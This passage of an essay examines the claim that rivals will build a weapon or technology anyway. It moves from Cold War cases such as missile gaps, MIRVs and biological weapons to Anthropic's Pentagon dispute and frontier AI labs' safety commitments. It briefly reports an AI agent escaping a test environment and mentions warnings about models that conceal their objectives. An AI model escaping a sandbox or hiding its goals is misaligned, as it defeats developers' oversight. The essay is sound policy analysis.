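Better evidence was available earlier. In April 1960 a group of American analysts reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. British analysts had made more accurate forecasts from much the same raw intelligence because they started from different assumptions. Satellite photographs settled the question. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* recounts that in January 1961 the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who had strongly believed in the gap, examined the pictures themselves. The Soviet launchers were large and should have been easy to spot, but the photographs showed none.

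The United States had not held back, so the episode cannot show how the Soviets would have responded to restraint. It does show that a forecast can be right about which weapon a rival will build but badly wrong about when and how many. The Soviets did eventually build a large force. An American estimate published by the US Department of State put it at 205–235 launchers in mid-1964, about the number that the earlier forecasts had predicted for 1961.

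By then the United States was well on its way to 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that with more accurate information about Soviet plans, America would not have needed so large an arsenal. It is hard to say how far the American build-up drove the Soviet one, because Moscow had its own reasons to want more missiles after backing down over Cuba in 1962. But the US government had corrected its mistake about the missile gap in 1961 and still kept most of the programme that the mistake had helped to justify.

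### Multiple warheads and missile defences

In 1970 the United States began to deploy MIRVs, the missiles with several separately aimed warheads that Bethe had opposed. The usual public reason was that more warheads would overwhelm the missile defences the Soviets were building around Moscow. But in testimony to Congress in 1968 and 1969, the Pentagon said the main reason was that the armed forces wanted to hit more targets. The Navy had ordered its designers to include multiple warheads as early as November 1964.

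The Soviets were behind the United States. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, recorded that they were developing missiles with several warheads but could not yet aim each one separately. The Soviets first tested separately aimed warheads (MIRVs) in 1973 and were deploying them by 1975. An official US Department of Defense history describes how these warheads, together with better accuracy and the great lifting power of Soviet missiles, became a real threat to the Minuteman force.

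MIRVs made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the enemy's. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy every silo with 200 missiles and keep 800. The Soviets had bigger missiles, so they could put more warheads on each one.

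The United States had three years to try to stop this before the first Soviet test, but neither side made a very serious offer. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed a ban on MIRVs that included inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed banning production and deployment but not tests, which would have let them catch up on the technology while the United States could not deploy its own. The historian Stephan Kieninger calls the outcome "the MIRV mistake" in *Diverting the Arms Race*, and Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the negotiations, later said he wished he had thought harder about a world full of MIRVs.

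Nobody can say whether the Soviets would have kept to a fair ban on MIRVs, because they were never offered one. They would probably have wanted MIRVs eventually anyway. But the outcome did not support the claim that it was better for America to build them first. America led for about five years, and then its land-based missiles were more vulnerable to attack than before.

The two governments had much more success limiting missile defences, which had given each side a reason to add offensive weapons. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), American planners in the late 1960s had aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over a tenth of the ICBM force, at Soviet defence sites alone. In May 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two defence sites. *Easing The Tensions*,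 a history published by Atomic Archive, explains that a second agreement froze the number of missiles for five years but did not limit the warheads on them. The ABM Treaty removed the main public argument for MIRVs, but the United States kept deploying them.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. Satellites could see launch sites and the huge radars that guided the interceptors, so neither side had to rely on the other's word. The Soviets did break the treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where it was not allowed, but that one radar did not give them a national missile defence. The United States spotted it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

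Because of its restraint, the United States had lost much of a technical lead of five to ten years by about 1980, as American research funding fell while the Soviet effort held fairly steady. But the United States could leave the treaty if its retaliatory forces came under threat, as stated in the briefing notes of 1972. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, describes the George W. Bush administration as determined to change the treaty fundamentally, and Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

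Both governments doubted that the defences of 1972 would work well, which must have made them easier to give up. Still, each side could build them and had started to, yet for three decades neither built more than a small system.

### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s, both superpowers had advanced biological weapons, which spread living microbes to kill or disable people, animals or crops (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally renounce its own, as the majority of the General Advisory Committee had wanted it to do with the Super.

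The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons worldwide. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the Soviet Union at first opposed the treaty, changed its mind in 1971, and then agreed with the United States on a text that left out the British draft's ban on research and its inspections. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

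At the end of 1971, as this text took shape, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them in a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year if war with America seemed near. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest such programme any country has undertaken.

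The West took almost two decades to confirm that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than sixty people and made the US government suspicious, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In October 1989, the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government about the programme up to fifteen times in 1990 and 1991. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it down, but inspections of the Russian military laboratories never properly began. Leitenberg notes that nobody outside knows whether or when the work ended.

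The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case for the claim that rivals build anyway, because the Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States had publicly stopped its own. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, traces the Soviet programme to a secret decree of 1928, issued after epidemics had killed more Russian soldiers than weapons had in three successive wars. According to Leitenberg, no other country had such a programme at the time.

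Zilinskas's explanation of the later expansion has little to do with America's choice. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and scientists who wanted to bring in genetic engineering found they could get money by "playing the military card". Zilinskas also points to the Soviet leaders' view of the threats around them and to how the state bought weapons. This explanation is partly guesswork, because Moscow has kept the documents on the decision secret.

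An American blunder complicates the story. The FBI and the US Army had been using double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, they kept sending messages that America was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

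Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their suggestion that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Party documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but they are too late to show what Soviet leaders believed in 1971. If the leaders did believe the messages, they thought American restraint was a lie, so they were not responding to restraint. Sakharov had predicted that Stalin would react the same way to an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb.

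In the terms used for the hydrogen bomb, the chance of a Soviet germ weapons programme was close to 1 whether or not America had one. Nixon's decision was therefore a mistake only if facing Soviet germ weapons without American ones was worse than both countries having them, and it is hard to see why it would have been. American anthrax could not have protected anybody from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, masks and early warning might have, and the convention allowed defensive work. The United States also kept thousands of nuclear weapons to answer an attack. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviets had a biological warhead for an ICBM, and their bombers could not spread germs over the continental United States outside Alaska. Western Europe and China were in more danger, but an American biological arsenal would have added little to what nuclear weapons already did for them.

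Stopping also brought benefits that did not depend on Moscow. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker considers it plausible that American planners feared a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb" that would let weak countries threaten a strong one. Nixon's announcement signalled to those countries that germ weapons were not worth the effort. Tucker calls this message misleading, because secret American trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale. An American programme could also help a rival directly. Leitenberg observes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its germ munitions.

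The treaty is easier to criticize than the renunciation. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a hydrogen bomb test is very hard to hide, but a fermenter in a vaccine factory is much easier to conceal. The United States gave up inspections that might have caught the violation, although the Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty that included them. Relying on Soviet compliance was a serious mistake, but Nixon's decision did not depend on it, since he made it more than two years before the treaty existed.

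### The neutron bomb and blinding lasers

The neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb designed to release more of its energy as neutrons and less as blast. Neutrons pass through armour, so NATO planners wanted to use the bomb to kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany while doing less damage to German towns. The plan became public in 1977, and protests followed across Western Europe. In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter postponed production.

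The Soviets campaigned loudly against the neutron bomb. Leonid Brezhnev told visiting American senators that year that the Soviet Union had tested one but had never started production. If this was true, the Soviets could build the bomb but did not much want it, probably because they had less use for a weapon against tanks. NATO had fewer tanks than they did and was not planning to invade. France developed a neutron bomb but never deployed it. China began work in 1977, soon after the American plan became public, and tested a design in the 1980s, but apparently did not deploy it.

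The United States itself went ahead when President Ronald Reagan ordered production in 1981. He kept the weapons on American soil, and his successors scrapped them after the Cold War. Carter's pause had delayed the weapon by about three years, and the allies it was meant to defend did not want it on their territory.

Blinding lasers are a rarer case because governments banned them before armies came to rely on them. By the early 1990s several countries, including the United States, were developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale. That autumn the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban and cancelled its best-known project, and in October governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against blinding lasers.

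The protocol bans using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not making them. It has no inspectors, and it permits lasers that only dazzle, as well as range-finders and other military lasers that may blind somebody by accident. Within those limits it seems to have worked, since no army is known to have adopted blinding as a regular method of war. Countries gave up little by complying, because a soldier whom a laser could blind could usually be shot instead. Generals also did not want their own troops blinded.

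### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

When a company refuses military work, its government can look for another supplier, so such refusals test the replacement claim more than the rival claim. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with machine learning, was the first well-known case in modern AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and some resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew its contract, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

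Palantir, a data-analysis company with long-standing ties to American intelligence agencies, became Maven's main contractor, and the project grew into a system that the armed forces use widely. Google removed the pledge about weapons from its principles in 2025. Its earlier refusal probably caused some delay, and it kept one of the strongest AI companies away from weapons work for several years, but it did not prevent the system that the employees had objected to.

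The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was much bigger. Anthropic had accepted some military work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the company had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and that Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks. But Anthropic's contracts prohibited two uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quoting a court opinion, lists them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

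In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use its product. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Amodei refused on 26 February, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to the same account, the government had previously applied that designation only to foreign companies.

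Competitors began to take Anthropic's place before the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI agreed on 23 February to "all lawful uses" of its Grok model in classified systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement hours after the government's break with Anthropic. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that eight companies, including Google, had signed agreements for classified networks by 1 May.

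In February a Pentagon official had conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because other companies' models were "just behind" for specialized government work. The replacement still took only months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". Michael also said that some users liked the new models better. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the transfer itself would have been hard to invent.

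The replacement claim therefore held for the contracts, but it is less clear that it held for the two uses Anthropic had refused. Nobody has shown that another company's model now does mass surveillance or controls an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon said it wanted neither. OpenAI says it also prohibits both. According to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*, OpenAI added wording on 2 March that its system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The public argument over Anthropic's refusal very likely prompted that change. This looks like an example of Glover's argument that refusing can influence other people even if it does not stop the work. However, outsiders cannot tell how much the wording restricts an agency that is already entitled to every lawful use.

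Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, and other suppliers will have noticed. The contract itself was small for the company, since Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) put its annual revenue at $14 billion. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Michael also called relying on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now buys from several companies, so the next refusal will be easier to work around.

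Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, and the courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down in the middle of an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, but the request was still pending in late November.

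### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the blinding-laser protocol. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether its rules would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

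The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a deal. In 1995 the United States changed its position on blinding lasers, and members adopted the ban within weeks. Autonomous weapons are much more useful to a modern army than blinding lasers, and the countries leading their development are the ones resisting limits. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale. A ban could still come before armies depend on these weapons, but there is less time than there was for lasers. No major military power has yet held back from developing them, so nobody knows how rivals would respond if one did.

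### How the cases compare

| Case | Who held back? | What did the rival or competitor do? | What did restraint cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Nobody | Built far fewer missiles than forecast, then many more | – |
| Multiple warheads | Nobody | Followed about five years later | – |
| Missile defences | Both, checked by satellite | Kept mostly to the limits | Part of a technical lead |
| Biological weapons | America; no inspections | Secretly expanded | Probably little |
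| Neutron bomb | America, for three years | Reportedly tested one, did not produce it | Little |
| Blinding lasers | Most countries; no inspections | Apparently complied | Little |
| Project Maven | Google | Took over the work | A contract |
| Limits on Claude | Anthropic | Took over nearly all the classified work | Billions of dollars, by its own account |
| Autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Development continues | – |

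Counting the rows would not reliably show how often rivals build anyway, because these cases are well known for public fights or broken promises. A weapon that two governments quietly decided was not worth the money leaves no famous dispute, so the list probably makes building look more inevitable than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because governments find it easiest to ban weapons they don't much want, such as blinding lasers. Those bans are weak evidence about weapons that could decide a war. Undiscovered cheating would also look like success. If a Soviet laboratory director had not defected in 1989, the Biological Weapons Convention might have been seen for years longer as proof that a treaty can work without inspectors.

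## How have frontier AI developers used the argument?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have used the inevitability argument to justify their work. Sam Altman used it in 2015 to propose what became OpenAI, and Anthropic uses it to explain why a company that fears advanced AI builds it. Both companies limited the argument with a promise. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a careful project that was close to success, and Anthropic said it would pause if its safety measures fell behind. In 2026 OpenAI left its promise out of its new principles, and Anthropic withdrew its own, partly because of what competitors might do.

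### Altman's email to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-style pay. The Tech Emails Files lists the message among the documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

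Altman claimed that humanity would build AI anyway, and that it would be better for someone other than Google to build it first. He had better grounds for the first claim than McMahon or Strauss had in 1949, because Google had openly bought DeepMind, a London laboratory trying to build general AI, the year before Altman wrote. He gave no reason in that passage for thinking Google would be worse than anyone else.

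Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". One reason he gave in 2016 was that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that he and Greg Brockman shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they did not want a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator either.

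OpenAI's founders planned some restraint. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", in an email printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. The rule did not cover building such technology.

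Trying to beat Google was also expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk insisted that OpenAI raise "billions" to be relevant beside Google. In December 2018, after leaving, he wrote in an email that OpenAI had no chance of mattering against DeepMind without a complete overhaul. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman described this email in court as "burned into my memory". Altman also testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Both men were defending themselves in a lawsuit, but they agreed that a small nonprofit could not compete with Google.

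### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI's effects on society. This is a form of the better-us-first claim, although OpenAI did not insist on being first and said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefited everyone.

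OpenAI then made its best-known promise, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

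The promise followed from the claim that it is better for "us" to get there first, provided that "us" meant any careful developer. It would also have taken one team out of the race at the most dangerous moment. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and was careful enough, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

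The promise is missing from the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with governments, international bodies and rival AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a much weaker commitment, because a company can collaborate for a while and then resume competing. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed, but he did not explain why the promise was missing. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside.

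Altman's reason may have been a view he expressed in a blog post that month, which Euronews quotes. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was "for no one to have the ring". Someone who believes that no single project should win has less reason to help one win. But the same belief seems at odds with the original plan to create the first general AI.

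OpenAI had also shortened its formal mission statement. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the 2024 version kept little except the aim that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", and no longer mentioned safety.

### OpenAI's position in late 2026

Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that competition did not justify rash decisions. He said that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down" before and promised that it would do so again (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

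About three weeks later, Altman reportedly took a different position with his staff, describing three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, lists them as an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the main laboratories, and one company getting far enough ahead to stop everyone else. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected the third, but said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position against Anthropic and others while it waited for everyone to agree. The account is third-hand, so the exact words may be unreliable.

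These positions are compatible if OpenAI will accept short delays but not falling behind. The company's next statement fits that reading. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should make the same commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. OpenAI wanted shared limits so that cautious laboratories would not be left behind, but it did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies obeyed it.

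In 2015 Altman thought almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. By November 2026 he was proposing that developers jointly agree how far to go, which makes sense only if rivals' behaviour can change. In 2018 OpenAI feared a competitive race, but Altman and Brockman later wrote in its *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "drives progress" and "helps prevent a concentration of power".

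### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Click2Houston's *Nobody has more to lose than OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026) describes Anthropic, which started in 2021, as the creation of seven former OpenAI leaders. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it expected AI to keep improving quickly because developers kept using more computing power. Its main reason for building large models was that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in very capable systems, so it argued that researchers who wanted to solve them needed such systems to study.

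Anthropic also wrote that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research rather than releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This resembles the replacement claim, since a product adds less to a race when other companies already sell something similar. The delay also shows that Anthropic did not at first treat competition as a reason to release a model as soon as it could.

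Anthropic makes its argument most plainly in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic admits that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this "a calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

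Anthropic states the rival claim only as an "if" in this passage and relies mostly on the better-us-first claim. Teller feared the hydrogen bomb in Soviet hands. Anthropic also fears what a careless developer's system might do by itself, whoever owns it, so its case depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. The company acknowledges in the same document that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

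### The end of the commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The rules required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic restated the commitment in October 2024 as a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and neither version depended on what rivals did.

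On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

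Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company gave up a commitment because of a forecast about its rivals. The Joint Chiefs also relied on a forecast in 1949, although they could find out far less about Soviet physics than Anthropic could about its competitors.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave less space to competition than to two other difficulties. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Anthropic thought these conditions might make it impossible for any one firm to meet the highest safety levels. It cited a RAND report which found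 that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Elsewhere the company emphasized competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

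The announcement also contains evidence that one company's actions can influence its rivals. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. It had also been able to introduce the next level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Its example had worked while restraint required fairly little sacrifice, and it expected restraint to require much more in the future.

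Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but they now depend on what competitors do. Most apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
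| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

No promise to delay covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation the inevitability argument is usually about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and it revised the policy in April to make this clearer, but it does not promise to pause in those cases.

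Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were now worthless. Anthropic can reply that it had always called the policy a living document and that it changed the rules before reaching the higher levels. That is a fair defence against the charge that it ignored a pause it owed, but it does not help anyone who had relied on the promise, because a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic did still act on principle in another case. Two days after the revision, it refused the Pentagon's terms, at a cost it estimates in the billions.

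### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". The filing later warns that the technology Anthropic sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also warns of models that conceal their objectives and of authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

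Nolan called the risk disclosures in Anthropic's S-1 perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger. Both can be right, since Nolan was comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with Anthropic's own earlier statements. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of how worried management is.

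As Mowshowitz reads the passages about competitors, Anthropic says it will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. It also says it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to do much of the work of improving AI. This is a commercial version of the claim about rivals. Investors could accept it without believing that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

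Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 with a scientific aim. Hassabis liked to describe it as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. They didn't need to argue that someone else would build general AI anyway, because hardly anyone else was seriously trying. Hassabis later adopted something like that argument as a reason not to slow down. Semafor reported in 2026 that he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both suggested that no company could slow development by itself without help from regulators.

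Musk announced xAI in July 2023, with the stated purpose of understanding the true nature of the universe. That March, he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. At the launch, he said he would still pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it and try to do it well. He was making the rival claim and then the better-us-first claim, much as Altman had in his email. Musk's main rival was now OpenAI, which he had helped found as an answer to Google. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as racing each other to build a superintelligence while agreeing that AI could wipe out humanity.

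Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their announcement, they called building safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time". They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They did not argue that someone else would build it anyway. Founding a new laboratory suggests they thought the existing ones would do it less well, but their stated reason would hold even without competitors.

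### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

This is the replacement claim, in almost the same words Bethe used about the hydrogen bomb. Hinton's version is more modest, because he calls it an excuse and so admits that it may not justify anything. He was also looking back on decades of work, not deciding whether to take a job. The Times added that when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about doing what is "technically sweet", but that he no longer did.

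Companies rarely make the full replacement claim, which is that the result would be the same whoever did the work. If that were true, there would be no reason to prefer Anthropic to a less careful laboratory, or OpenAI to Google. A company that says it should be at the front of AI development has to argue both that others will build AI and that they will build it worse.

### From Google to China

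China became prominent in the developers' arguments later than Google did. In July 2024, Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world faced a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, naming Russia and China. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how narrow the American lead was.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

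The table classifies the main statements. Some developers implied a claim without making it, and a few entries are therefore matters of judgement.

| Statement | Rival | Rival claim | Replacement claim | Better-us-first claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founding aim, 2010 | None | No | No | No |
| Altman's email, 2015 | Google | Yes | No | Yes, for anyone but Google |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Careless projects | Implied | No | Yes, unless a careful project is ahead |
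| *Core Views*, 2023 | Not named | Implied | Partly, in the delay of Claude | Yes |
| Hinton, 2023 | Other researchers | No | Yes | No |
| Musk on xAI, 2023 | OpenAI and others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Not named | No | No | Implied |
| Altman in the Washington Post, 2024 | China and Russia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Less careful developers | As an "if" | No | Yes |
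| Amodei's essay, 2026 | Other companies, then authoritarian states | Yes | Nearly, for a single company | Yes |
| Scaling policy, 2026 | Developers with weak safeguards | Yes, as a forecast | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Less cautious laboratories | Only without shared rules | No | Implied |

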